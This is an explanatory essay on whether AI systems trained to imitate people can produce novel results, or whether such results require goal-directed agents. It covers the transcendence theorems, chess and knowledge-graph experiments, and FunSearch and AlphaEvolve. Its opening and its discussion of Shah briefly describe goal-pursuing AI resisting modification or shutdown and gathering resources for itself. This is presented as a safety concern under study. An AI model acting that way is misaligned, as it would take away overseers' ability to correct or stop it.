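# Imitation and Goal-Directed AI: Do Novel Results Require a System That Maximises Something?

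## The two designs and the argument that novelty needs goals

Developers have two main ways of making an AI system behave competently. They can train it on records of what people wrote or did, so that it learns to produce what a person would probably write or do next. Or they can build a system that chooses actions because of the results it expects from them. Many current systems combine the two. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for example, are first trained on enormous amounts of human text, then trained further to give answers that score higher.

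Researchers in AI safety care about the difference because a system that pursues outcomes may pursue them in ways its makers dislike, and may have reason to resist when they try to change it or switch it off. A system that does what a person would have done seems safer. The argument against relying on imitation is that copying people yields only what people already do, so anyone who wants new science from AI will have to build a system that pursues outcomes.

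### Learning to copy

An *imitation objective* is a training target that rewards a model for giving high probability to what people actually wrote or did. In symbols, training minimises the average, over all the recorded examples, of

$$-\log p(\text{what the person did next} \mid \text{context})$$

A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from its context, which is the text so far. The lower the probability it gave the actual next token, the larger the penalty. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) applies the same rule to an expert's actions of any kind, a method called behaviour cloning. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats next-token prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning. So a network that learns steering from human drivers and one that learns prose from human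 writers can share an objective. An *imitator* is a model whose abilities come from such an objective, and a *base model* is a language model that has been trained on human text but not yet on reward.

Suppose 70% of writers continue "the meeting starts at" with "nine" and 30% with "ten". A model that gives "nine" probability q and "ten" probability 1 − q has an average penalty of −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.7. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.61 at q = 0.7, 0.69 if the model splits its probability evenly, and 1.39 if it puts 99% on "nine", even though "nine" is the more common answer.

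More generally, minimising this penalty amounts to minimising the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the distribution of the data, as *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains, so these probabilities come to reflect the frequencies in the training data. The penalty does not depend on whether nine o'clock is a good time for a meeting.

### Choosing for results

A *goal-directed agent* chooses actions because of the outcomes it expects from them. Katja Grace (2021) describes goal-directedness as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. The textbook version has a *utility function* U, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers preferred. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

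$$\sum_{\text{outcomes}} P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{action}) \times U(\text{outcome})$$

Suppose such an agent schedules the meeting, with U equal to 1 if everyone attends and 0 otherwise. It forecasts a 0.5 probability of full attendance at 9:00, 0.4 at 10:00 and 0.8 at 11:15, so it chooses 11:15. No writer in the data ever chose that time, and a good imitator would give it a probability near zero. If the forecasts are wrong, the agent has chosen a bad time with equal confidence.

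*Reinforcement learning* is the usual way of training for results. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, by which a system picks its next action or word, and a *reward* is a score that the training procedure gives to behaviour. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with high expected reward by letting the system act, scoring what it does, and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. The finished policy need not compute the sum above, because it may have learned habits that happened to score well.

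Training on reward and training on imitation give a model different probabilities. If the training had rewarded correct guesses about the meeting, the best policy would be to answer "nine" every time, which would be right 70% of the time. A faithful imitator would answer "nine" 70% of the time and "ten" otherwise, and would be right only 58% of the time. There is some evidence of this difference in real models. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) predicts that, under certain conditions, a language model's confidence will match its accuracy after training on an imitation objective, and finds no reason to expect the match to survive training on reward. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so after.

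### Where a goal can sit

Whether an AI system "maximises something" is a trivial question if it is about training, because every training procedure of this sort optimises a number, even when the objective is imitation. It is more useful to ask where in the whole arrangement a standard of success is applied, and there are three candidates.

A system's training signal can differ from its own aims. The signal might be prediction accuracy, a reward for winning games, or the approval of human raters. The aims are whatever outcomes, if any, the system's choices reliably steer towards once training is over. Scott Alexander, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a person whose job is to predict the text of an old manuscript. The person might telephone the librarian at Oxford and ask what it contains. GPT, a language model whose training rewards accurate prediction, just continues the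 text, though it could probably explain how to make such a call. Alexander adds, drawing on the pseudonymous writer Janus, that a text predictor that isn't an agent can still play the part of one if the text calls for a character with plans.

The goal may also be in a surrounding program that selects among outputs. For example, a program can draw a hundred answers from an imitator, pass them to a *verifier* (a program or judge that checks whether an answer is right or how good it is) and keep the best. The imitator's weights don't change, but the system as a whole now favours successful answers over typical ones. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo has a similar structure, with networks that suggest and evaluate moves inside a program that searches through possible continuations. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, considers AlphaGo goal-directed while the search runs but says the networks alone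 are not, even though they could still beat most people.

### Grades of novelty, and what control means

A *novel result* is a correct or useful output that is absent from the training data. The requirement that it be correct or useful matters, since almost any long random string is absent from the training data too. Novel results come in three grades:

- **Better than any one source.** A chess program plays more strongly than every player whose games it studied, without using an idea unknown to all of them.
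- **A new combination of known ideas.** Someone applies a technique from one field to a problem in another, where nobody had tried it.
- **A new concept.** The result needs an idea that the data did not contain, as calculus once did.

The boundaries between the grades are blurry, particularly between a clever combination and a new concept, and a judge has to know the training data well to tell them apart. Research on imitators has covered the grades unevenly. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) distinguishes three ways for an imitator to outperform its sources: averaging out their errors, drawing on each source in its area of expertise, and combining what several of them know. The first two belong to the lowest grade and the third to the middle one. The paper leaves "skill discovery", the closest thing to a new concept, outside its framework.

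A system is controllable, as the term is used here, to the extent that people can foresee its behaviour from the examples it learned from, correct it when it goes wrong, and stop it when they ask. A system might do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. For example, a program that halts immediately on command may still behave bizarrely until then.

To predict what an imitator will do, one can look at what people did in similar cases. With a capable agent, one may know the result without knowing how the agent will reach it. Shah gives the example of an ordinary player facing the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who could not predict Carlsen's moves but could predict that Carlsen would win. Knowing the result is enough in chess, but when an agent works in a company or a laboratory, the steps it takes matter a good deal because any harm to bystanders would occur there.

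### The argument in premises

With these terms in hand, the case that novelty needs goals runs as follows.

1. Human behaviour sets the limit of what copying can produce.
2. To get past that limit, a system has to search among options that nobody has demonstrated.
3. Search needs a standard of success, because most undemonstrated options are worthless.
4. The strongest systems driven by such a standard are goal-directed agents.

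Therefore AI powerful enough to find what no human has found will be goal-directed.

A theorem supports Premise 1 in a restricted setting. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) suppose that several experts label examples, with each expert equally likely to label any given one. An ideal imitator then reproduces the average of the experts' probability distributions. Its expected score is the average of their scores, so it cannot exceed the best expert's score. For example, experts who score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 yield an imitator that scores 0.6. The proof covers only models that draw their answers in exactly the proportions they learned.

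A result that Rohatgi and colleagues build on supports the same conclusion. For any measure of quality between 0 and 1, an imitator's expected quality is at least its demonstrator's minus a term for the distance between the two. That distance shrinks as examples accumulate, provided the network can represent the demonstrator. The bound is meant to show that a good copy won't be much worse than its source. But the distance is the same in both directions, so a near-perfect copy also cannot score far above its source on any such measure.

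Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejects an inference people often draw from this, that training on human text cannot make a system smarter than the people who wrote it. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a post Yudkowsky said in the comments was aimed at this claim, argues that predicting what someone writes can take more ability than writing it. The internet probably contains a list that gives the product of two primes and then the primes. Whoever wrote the list only had to multiply, but a model that predicts it perfectly has to factor the product, which for large primes is far beyond any human. The training objective therefore keeps rewarding ability past the human level.

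One good reply is that we can infer little about what a network of limited size will learn from what a perfect score on its objective would require, since spending capacity on hopeless predictions would not improve its score. Another raises the question of whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict people or by copying the reasoning steps they wrote down. A third is about a future GPT trained on every human chess game. It might need a brilliant understanding of chess to predict Carlsen's moves, but it would still play human chess and lose to Stockfish, a program built to win. This suggests that Yudkowsky may be discussing how much ability training puts into a model, while the theorem may be about how good the model's outputs are when it uses that ability to predict.

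Premises 2 and 3 are easier to accept, at least for new concepts. There are so many possible proofs, molecules and business plans that a system choosing blindly would almost never find a good one. Steven Byrnes relies on the same improbability in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), arguing that impressive feats can only be explained by copying people or by searching for actions that fulfil desires. How much search a new combination requires is still an open question, because a model that has learned two fields may connect them just by continuing a text.

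Premise 4 takes the argument from a standard of success to an agent, and the three possible locations of a goal matter most here. A verifier outside the model supplies a standard, but this does not imply that any part of the system makes its own plans or cares what happens after it returns an answer. Defenders of premise 4 reply that such systems will lose to agents, which can apply the standard to everything they do, including choosing problems and acquiring tools. That is a claim about competition between designs, and evidence could overturn it. Some writers have looked for a firmer basis for the premise in coherence theorems, which concern what consistent preferences require.

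### Shah on why people would build agents

In "Will humans build goal-directed agents?" (2019), Shah starts from the view that intelligence alone does not force a system to have goals, and asks why people might build goal-directed systems anyway. One reason is novelty, since goal-directed behaviour can find ways of achieving our ends that we would not have thought of, as with AlphaGo's move 37. Shah also describes goal-directed behaviour as one of the few known methods for exceeding human performance.

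Shah calls this a good argument, but it is weaker than the four premises because "one of the few methods" leaves room for others, and the post suggests some. A person could decide each day what an agent should do, so that the agent plans only a day ahead, though Shah does not claim this would be safe. Developers could have a system learn human reasoning and then run that reasoning for longer than any human could. Or a system could stay uncertain about the goal and ask when its options differ widely.

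Shah's post discusses imitation only briefly, giving an imitation-trained system as an example of an agent that acts in the world without being goal-directed. Shah guesses that reinforcement learning is the paradigm most likely to *exceed* human performance, but does not predict whether imitation will reach human level first. Shah has doubts even about that guess, because the reinforcement learners of the time mostly repeated what had worked before, and training one to run a company by trial and error would take many complete careers as a chief executive. Shah concludes that whatever produces an artificial chief executive will probably not be plain reinforcement learning, and may not be goal-directed. The post predates the large language models that have since made imitation of text the usual starting point for general AI systems.

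Shah's follow-up, *AI safety without goal directed behavior* (2019), maintains that superintelligent AI would quite likely be goal-directed by default, for economic reasons, but that nothing makes this outcome necessary, so people should look for alternatives. Shah does not claim to know how to build them.

Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory and AI safety, raised the sharpest challenge in the discussion under the first post. If the person being copied has goals, Dai asked, how can an imitator predict that person in an unfamiliar situation without doing the same goal-directed computation? Shah partly agreed, saying that an imitator of humans would be about as goal-directed as humans are. But Shah had in mind a system that keeps learning from the person, so that when the person takes up a new goal, the system follows. Such a system, unsure what the person would do, should be less inclined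 than a human to gather resources or protect itself for its own purposes. Shah conceded that "goal-directed" might be the wrong word for the property that matters.

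## How a model trained to copy people can outperform them

A theorem supports the argument's first premise, that human behaviour limits what copying can produce. The theorem is sound, but it depends on assumptions that ordinary uses of language models break. When those assumptions fail, a model can score higher than everyone it learned from, which Zhang and colleagues call *transcendence*.

### The ceiling

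The definition needs a way of scoring answers. Let r(x, y) be the reward for giving answer y to question x, and let R(f) be the average reward that f, which may be a person or a model, earns over a set of test questions. If the training data come from k sources, f₁ to f_k, an imitator f̂ transcends them when

$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

So the imitator has to beat the best single source over the whole test. It is not enough to beat the average source, or to beat each source on at least one question.

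Zhang and colleagues consider a perfect imitator, which has unlimited data and can represent any pattern in it. It learns the average of its sources' probabilities:

$$\hat f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

Expected reward is a weighted sum of these probabilities, so averaging the probabilities averages the rewards as well:

$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

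More data or a bigger network would make no difference, because this imitator already copies its sources perfectly. The ceiling depends mainly on the assumptions that the model draws its answers in the proportions it learned and that every source is equally likely to answer every question. If either assumption fails, the imitator may exceed the ceiling.

### Turning down the temperature

Sampling temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most likely outputs, and users can change it after training. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to 1. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and as τ approaches 0 the model almost always gives its most likely output.

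Suppose that on each question in a long test, 40% of the sources give the right answer, 30% give one wrong answer and 30% give another. Suppose too that different sources are right on different questions, so that each is right 40% of the time overall. A model that gives each answer as often as the sources do will also be right 40% of the time. But the right answer is the most common one on every question, so a model that always gives its most probable answer will always be right, just as a vote among the sources would be.

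The vote goes wrong when people share a mistake. If 60% of the sources hold the same misconception and 40% know the right answer, lowering the temperature makes the model give the wrong answer more often.

| Temperature | Correct, when errors split 30/30 | Correct, when 60% share one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 2% |
| approaching 0 | 100% | 0% |

A low temperature amplifies whatever answer is most common, and a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell from the model's probabilities which column applies. It also matters that different people are right on different questions, because if the same 40% were right every time, the model's top answers would be no better than theirs.

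Zhang and colleagues prove that even a model trained on just one expert can outperform that expert if the expert's mistakes are random. An expert who knows every answer, but half the time picks at random from ten options, is right 55% of the time. The right answer is still by far the expert's most likely answer, so a model that copies the expert is almost always right when sampled at low temperature.

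They prove a similar result for specialists. If ten people are each perfect in a different one of ten equally common fields and guess among four options in the other nine, each is right 32.5% of the time. On any question, one person knows the answer and the other nine spread their guesses evenly, so the right answer gets 32.5% of the probability and each wrong one gets 22.5%. The most probable answer is again always right. This only works if the people who don't know guess at random, but real non-specialists often believe the same wrong thing.

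### The chess experiment

To test whether trained models behave this way, Zhang and colleagues drew on a dataset of about a billion games from Lichess, a free online chess site. They trained several 50-million-parameter transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models), each only on games by players below a chosen rating. The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without access to a board, the rules or anyone's rating. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish set to three different strengths, and forfeited a game if it failed five times to produce a legal move.

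At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached around 1500. They outperformed the players they had learned from only at low temperatures, as the theorem predicts. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not outperform those players.

The improvement came mostly from a few positions in each game. Weak players often play sensibly until they blunder, and if they blunder in different ways, the sensible move is still the most common one. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of the expected chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by over 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23% to 30%.

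The idea of a vote applies only loosely here. Most positions after about move 15 are new, so the data contains no votes on them, and the model has to treat an unfamiliar position like similar ones from its training data. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's internal representations reflected which side was ahead, which may be how it does this.

They attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. They measured how widely players' choices spread in common positions, and found the most spread among players rated up to 1000, less among those up to 1300, and the least among those up to 1500. They suggest that a player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player with random errors added, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in this way. If most players at a level misunderstand the same thing, a vote among them won't correct it.

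I think this is plausible but not established. The evidence comes from three models, and the measurement leaves out most of the middle game, where positions are too rare to compare. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that a network of this size, playing from written moves alone, may not be able to get much past a rating of 1500 whatever games it learns from.

In a smaller test, language models of up to 7 billion parameters also scored higher at low temperatures on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark. This supports the idea that lower temperatures remove errors, but it doesn't show that the models outperformed the people whose text they learned from. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors isn't evidence that a model could devise solutions that a human expert couldn't.

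### Voting, choosing and combining

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Natalie Abreu and colleagues studied three ways a model can outperform its sources. They invented a world and a set of simulated experts who each know part of it. The world is a knowledge graph, a network in which every link is a fact, with about 25,000 fictional entities and 54,500 facts, such as that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss. Because the names are made up, the facts can't have appeared in a model's earlier training. Each expert has its own version of the graph and writes short paragraphs from it. The researchers trained a model on these paragraphs and had it complete sentences such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is".

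In the *denoising* experiment, every expert wrote about everything and made independent errors. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model got over 80% of the facts right at low temperature. The correct answer can be the most common one even when only twenty experts know it, because the other eighty give different wrong answers. At temperature 1, the model's accuracy was close to the experts'.

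*Selection* depends on people writing more about what they know, and it can correct the shared misconception in the table. If each person in the informed 40% writes three times as much about the question as each person in the misinformed 60%, two-thirds of the text will be correct, and the top answer will be right again.

Selection can even break the ceiling at temperature 1, since it removes the assumption that every source is equally likely to answer every question. Imagine a lawyer who is always right about law and always wrong about medicine, and a doctor who is the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of legal and medical questions, both score 50%. If the lawyer wrote 90% of the legal text and the doctor 90% of the medical text, a faithful imitator scores 90%. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that transcendence requires

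$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_a - r_b)(g_a - g_b)\big] > 0$$

where r is an expert's expected reward on a question and g is the share of the text on that question that the expert wrote. In words, whoever is better on a question has to be the one who tends to write about it. This is necessary but not sufficient, because an expert who is better at everything will still beat any mixture with a worse one.

The researchers split the graph into 5,000 areas of expertise and gave each expert 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy, and it did better the more strictly experts kept to their own areas. But the experiment covered only fairly strict experts. Even in the loosest setting, an expert who knew nothing about an area left out 80% of the facts they could have written about it. People on the internet may write more freely about subjects they don't know.

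In the *generalisation* experiment, no single expert knows the full answer. For example, one expert knows that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, another knows who heads the government there, and the model has to name the head of government of the place where Glimmerhold died. Abreu and colleagues used a larger model here, with a billion parameters, and experts who made no errors. They also included 80,000 two-step facts in which the same expert knew both steps, to teach the model what such questions look like.

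The model learned the single facts almost perfectly, yet it answered only 34% of the questions that crossed between experts. A crude shortcut, which ignores the person or place asked about and gives whichever name of the right type appears most often with the second relation (here, "head of government"), gets 20%. Wording the single facts in more varied ways raised the model's score to 37%. Writing down the intermediate name before answering splits a question that no single expert could answer into two that one expert or another could, and letting the model do this raised its score to over 60%.

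A model could answer two-step questions by memorising the examples or by learning to combine single facts. According to the paper, memorising takes one entry per example, while combining takes one entry per fact plus a fixed overhead for linking them. Combining is therefore simpler once the examples sufficiently outnumber the facts, and a learner biased towards simple solutions should find it. The experiment had 80,000 examples and 54,500 facts, so it seems to meet this condition unless the overhead is large. The model still got about two-thirds of the questions wrong when it had to answer directly, so the bias towards simplicity seems weaker in real training than in the argument.

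The combining is mechanical, and no model in the experiments could come up with a fact or method that the experts lacked. Abreu and colleagues leave out such "skill discovery", and training on reward is the more obvious place to look for it.

### Does predicting a text take more ability than writing it?

Yudkowsky's argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* allows for a model to have abilities that none of its sources had. A cryptographic hash is a short code that is easy to compute from a text and practically impossible to turn back into it. A file that gives each hash before its text is therefore much easier to write than to predict, like the list of products followed by their prime factors. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, so predicting it may require more insight than any scientist had beforehand. A person may also spend days on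 an essay that a model has to predict one word at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each word.

In the main reply beneath the post, a critic objected to the claim that GPT's training task is harder than being a human. The critic argued that brains also try to predict their sensory input, and that doing this perfectly would be as hard as predicting the internet. Yudkowsky answered that the post meant only that being a human is not enough to solve GPT's task. The critic had agreed from the start that the task doesn't cap a model at human level, but objected to the reasoning.

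The remaining disagreement is about what a network of limited capacity will learn. The critic distinguishes systematic human errors from random ones. The simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to reproduce the reasoning that leads to it, mistake included. Random errors are like lottery numbers, and trying to predict them would be a waste. Another commenter imagines a game of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption. A player who ignores the message wins a third of the time, and we learn nothing interesting about that player from the difficulty of perfect play.

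In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people work through web text and guess each next token. The participants were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model of 2020, was right 56% of the time. A model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice didn't seem to help much. Seven people made over 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and did no better than the rest.

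Some of the gap may come from people's unfamiliarity with tokens, since it shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole words. In a second experiment, which estimated the probabilities people would assign, people also did worse than fairly small models. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cautions that the models may have an advantage because they store more general knowledge than a person, and that a good predictor may still be bad at planning.

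Models passed humans at prediction while they were still worse than humans at answering questions and writing code. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that being human is not enough for the prediction task. But it also shows that superhuman prediction implies little about whether a model is superhuman at anything else.

### What a limited predictor learns

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested what networks learn when predicting data is harder than producing it. They quote a murder mystery example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. To predict the culprit's name at the end, a reader has to work it out from the evidence, while the novelist may have picked the murderer first and written the clues to fit.

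One of their experiments resembles the list of primes. It uses a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each on or off and that change together according to a fixed rule. Computing the row eight steps later is easy, but working out the earlier row from the later one is probably very hard for the rule they chose. A transformer that predicted forwards reached the best possible score, but one that predicted backwards fell short because it didn't fully learn the reverse computation, even though training rewarded doing so.

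In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues hid some of the starting cells and had a model predict the row four steps later. Here the model did learn something that wasn't needed by the program that produced the data, which had all the cells. The model's results were consistent with trying every possible setting of the hidden cells and discarding those that conflicted with the output so far. But the computation required for training grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, so finding the primes used in real encryption this way would be infeasible.

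The extra ability requires far fewer resources when a shortcut exists. In a third experiment, a program generated sequences of 512 symbols from a table of probabilities, and the model received only part of the table. The model learned to use that part and to estimate the rest from the symbols that had already appeared, although the program, again, never estimated anything.

Learning to make a hard prediction can also help a model with other tasks. Finzi and colleagues trained one chess model on records that gave the moves and then the final position, and another on records that gave the final position first, so that it had to infer the moves that led to it. After further training on new tasks, the second model was clearly better at judging which side was ahead in a position, though the two were about equal at solving chess puzzles.

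Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes a case from a working chatbot. Researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude predicts where a line of text will break, and found that it tracks the number of characters using curves in a six-dimensional space. People who type such text usually leave the line breaks to their software, so the model developed this method itself, given only an incentive to predict.

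These results support Yudkowsky's general point that a predictor can acquire skills that the producer of the data never used. They also suggest that it acquires only the skills its computing resources allow. Factoring large numbers and reversing hashes are vivid examples, but a real model would probably not learn to do either.

### Ability and behaviour

Suppose a model could factor perfectly, and someone let it write its own list at temperature 1. It would produce a large number, factor it and print the primes. The list would look just like the human's, so readers couldn't tell that the model had done something far harder than multiplication. The ability would be apparent only if a user entered a product and asked for its factors.

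Yudkowsky's argument and the ceiling theorem can both be correct, because a model that faithfully copies the written record can outperform the people who wrote it without outperforming the record itself. The theorem compares the model with what its sources wrote. Every product in the list is followed by the right factors, so the record scores 100% and the model can only tie. But the writer would fail if asked to factor one of those numbers. Finished text is often better than anything its author could produce on the spot, because the author worked in a different order, revised for days or waited for an experiment to finish.

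Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress playing a character who makes mistakes. The actress has to know which mistakes to make, but she is less error-prone than the character. If the comparison is right, sampling from the predictor at temperature 1 will reproduce the character's mistakes without showing the predictor's ability to avoid them.

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Steven Byrnes rejects the comparison, arguing that Yudkowsky is thinking of human prediction, where we expect something and then separately decide what to do about it. Seeing someone take up skateboarding may make you want to try it if you admire them, or avoid it if you despise them. What you observe affects what you do only through what you want. A base model has no such step, because training turns the observation that the next letter is "a" directly into a tendency to output "a" in that context. Byrnes therefore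 sees no need for an actress behind the performance, and thinks that current language models owe their abilities mainly to imitation. Some caveats apply, including that a model may generalise in ways a person wouldn't, and that much of its training text is fiction or raw data.

I think Byrnes has a good reason to doubt that an imitator has wants of its own, but this doesn't refute the claim that an imitator can outperform the people it copies. If a network did learn to factor because that improved its predictions, the same direct route from prediction to output would make it print the right factors, even if the person who wrote the list was worse at factoring.

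Text sampled from a model can also show less ability than an ordinary writer has. To make a file of hashes followed by their texts, a person writes a sentence, runs a program to get its hash, and puts the hash first. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post points out that a network could in principle do the same by choosing a sentence internally, computing its hash and then printing both. But training on prediction would hardly ever reward this, because the hashes in the data belong to other people's sentences, and choosing its own sentence would hardly ever help the model predict them. The model instead learns to print random-looking characters followed by an unrelated sentence. A verifier that checked every pair would reject almost all of them.

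## Searching, conditioning and combining copies of an imitator

Developers can draw thousands of answers from an imitator and use a verifier to keep the best. This can be useful even if the verifier rejects almost all of them, because one right answer may be enough. Developers can also ask the imitator for the kind of behaviour that came with success in its training data, or let a person consult many copies of it at once. None of these steps changes the imitator's weights, although the proposal for combining copies then trains the imitator on the results.

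### Many tries

Suppose each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others. All k answers are wrong with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one right answer is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If p is 1 in 10,000, ten thousand tries succeed about 63% of the time and thirty thousand about 95%. If p is 0, more tries don't help. Researchers debating what training on reward adds use a related measure, pass@k, which is the share of problems solved in at least one of k attempts.

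A language model gives nearly every string some probability, so p is rarely 0, but it can be too small for repeated sampling to find the answer. Suppose an answer takes 20 unusual steps and the model takes each of them 1 time in 100. The whole answer then has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, and a trillion tries would almost certainly fail. But if a verifier can check each step as it is taken, each step needs about 100 tries and the whole answer about 2,000. A score that measures partial progress can therefore make it feasible to find an answer that the model would in practice never write in one go.

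Lowering the sampling temperature, which helps an imitator outperform its sources, is a bad idea here. It makes the tries nearly identical, and ten thousand copies of one answer are no better than one. With a good verifier it is better to keep the variety and let the verifier remove the errors. (Power sampling, which favours whole answers that have high probability under the model, does without a verifier.)

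### FunSearch

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a search of this kind built at Google DeepMind. One of its problems is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with n dimensions and three positions along each axis, without any three lying on a line (lines that leave one side of the grid re-enter on the other). Such a set of points is called a cap set. Mathematicians know the largest possible size only up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions, there are around 3¹⁶⁰⁰ possibilities to search, but checking a proposed set is easy.

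The user writes a program that scores candidates, plus a skeleton that adds points one at a time in order of priority. FunSearch has to find the function that assigns the priorities, starting from a trivial one. It repeats four steps:

1. Draw two earlier functions from a database, favouring high scorers and short ones, and put them in a prompt with the worse one labelled version 0 and the better one version 1.
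2. Have a language model write version 2.
3. Run the result and score it, discarding anything that takes too long or gives invalid output.
4. Store the rest in the database with their scores.

The database is divided into separate populations of programs. Every four hours FunSearch wipes the worse half of them and restarts each with the best program from a surviving population, so that the whole search doesn't get stuck on one mediocre idea.

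The model was Codey, which Google had trained on a large amount of code, and its weights stayed fixed throughout. Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe it made little use of the problem's context, and regard it as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs with an occasional interesting idea. They found that the exact choice of model didn't matter much.

After about a million samples, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. Only 4 of 140 runs found it, so a team that stopped after ten runs would have had about a 25% chance of finding it.

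People contributed more to a second result, on how fast the largest cap sets grow with the number of dimensions. FunSearch first raised the lower bound on the growth rate from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the program behind this result and noticed that it treated the coordinates symmetrically, in four groups of three. They restricted the search to sets with this kind of symmetry and raised the bound to 2.2202. This was the largest improvement in 20 years, though the result is still far below the upper bound of 2.756.

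FunSearch also wrote rules for packing items into bins as they arrive. A standard rule, best fit, puts each item in the fullest bin with room for it. The new rules do this only when the fit is very tight, and otherwise leave a larger space that a later item might fill. On simulated data with 100,000 items, FunSearch's rule used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for best fit.

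These results can't have come from the training data, because nobody had found them before. The packing rule looks like a new combination of familiar considerations. The cap set is harder to grade because it shares some properties with a known construction in six dimensions, but it probably belongs with the packing rule. The symmetry, which was the new idea that helped most, was implicit in a program until people recognised it.

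In FunSearch, only the scoring program and the loop around it contain the goal. The model completes a file of code and does not need to represent what the score is for. FunSearch therefore supports the premise that search needs a standard of success, but it counts against inferring that search needs a goal-directed agent, at least on problems where a program can score partial progress. Romera-Paredes and colleagues excluded theorem proving because it was unclear how to score an unfinished proof.

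### AlphaEvolve and its successors

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) scaled up the same loop. It edits files of up to hundreds of lines, while FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines. Its prompts include earlier programs with their scores, and it needs thousands of samples rather than the millions FunSearch needed. Unlike FunSearch, it also benefits from stronger models.

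AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications of individual numbers, which works for complex numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. Other methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but they don't work when applied repeatedly to the blocks of larger matrices, which is where the saving adds up. AlphaEvolve improved a standard optimisation program through 15 successive changes, and the improved program found the method.

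Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Some gains were tiny, such as lowering one bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924. These results are weaker evidence about imitators than FunSearch's, because AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 models, which Google had not trained by imitation alone.

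The loop can be much simpler than AlphaEvolve's. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a single Python script that makes one model call per iteration and keeps no database of past programs. For $28, the script broke ten records on Packomania, a website that lists the best known circle packings.

AlphaEvolve uses a fixed procedure, designed by people, to decide which programs to build on. Other developers have handed more of the search to the model. In *AgentDiscover* (2026), an agent runs its own search while a verifier scores the results. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, used teams of Gemini 4 agents that share a wiki of results and dead ends and criticise one another's proposals at scheduled conferences.

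The researchers were looking for quantum computer programs that use fewer resources. Ordinary computers can run only small or restricted programs of this kind, so the search could not score programs by running them, as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve do. Instead, the researchers wrote each task in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The agents have to supply a program, a figure for its resource use, and proofs that it does the job with those resources. Each proof either passes or fails, but the agents can keep lowering the resource use, so the search still has a graded score.

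Resource use here means the number of qubits multiplied by the number of T gates, a demanding operation. For computing the arcsine function, the agents cut resource use from over 108 million to 370,000, a factor of more than 290. Most of this reduction didn't depend on proofs, since the agents had already reached 415,000 with circuits that an ordinary computer can test. The proofs mattered more for a simulation of fusion fuel, where resource use fell by a factor of 11.8. The main improvement was to represent electrons by their positions while applying the forces between them, which let the program use the fact that at most two electrons can occupy the same grid point.

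That is a combination of known ideas. A program for finding every marked item in a list may be more original. Part of its advantage comes from combining published methods, but the largest gains come from what Shirobokov and colleagues describe as a new mechanism. The program holds many sets of candidates in superposition and steers towards the sets that contain every remaining target. This is the closest of these results to a new concept, although it relies on quantum walks, which are not new.

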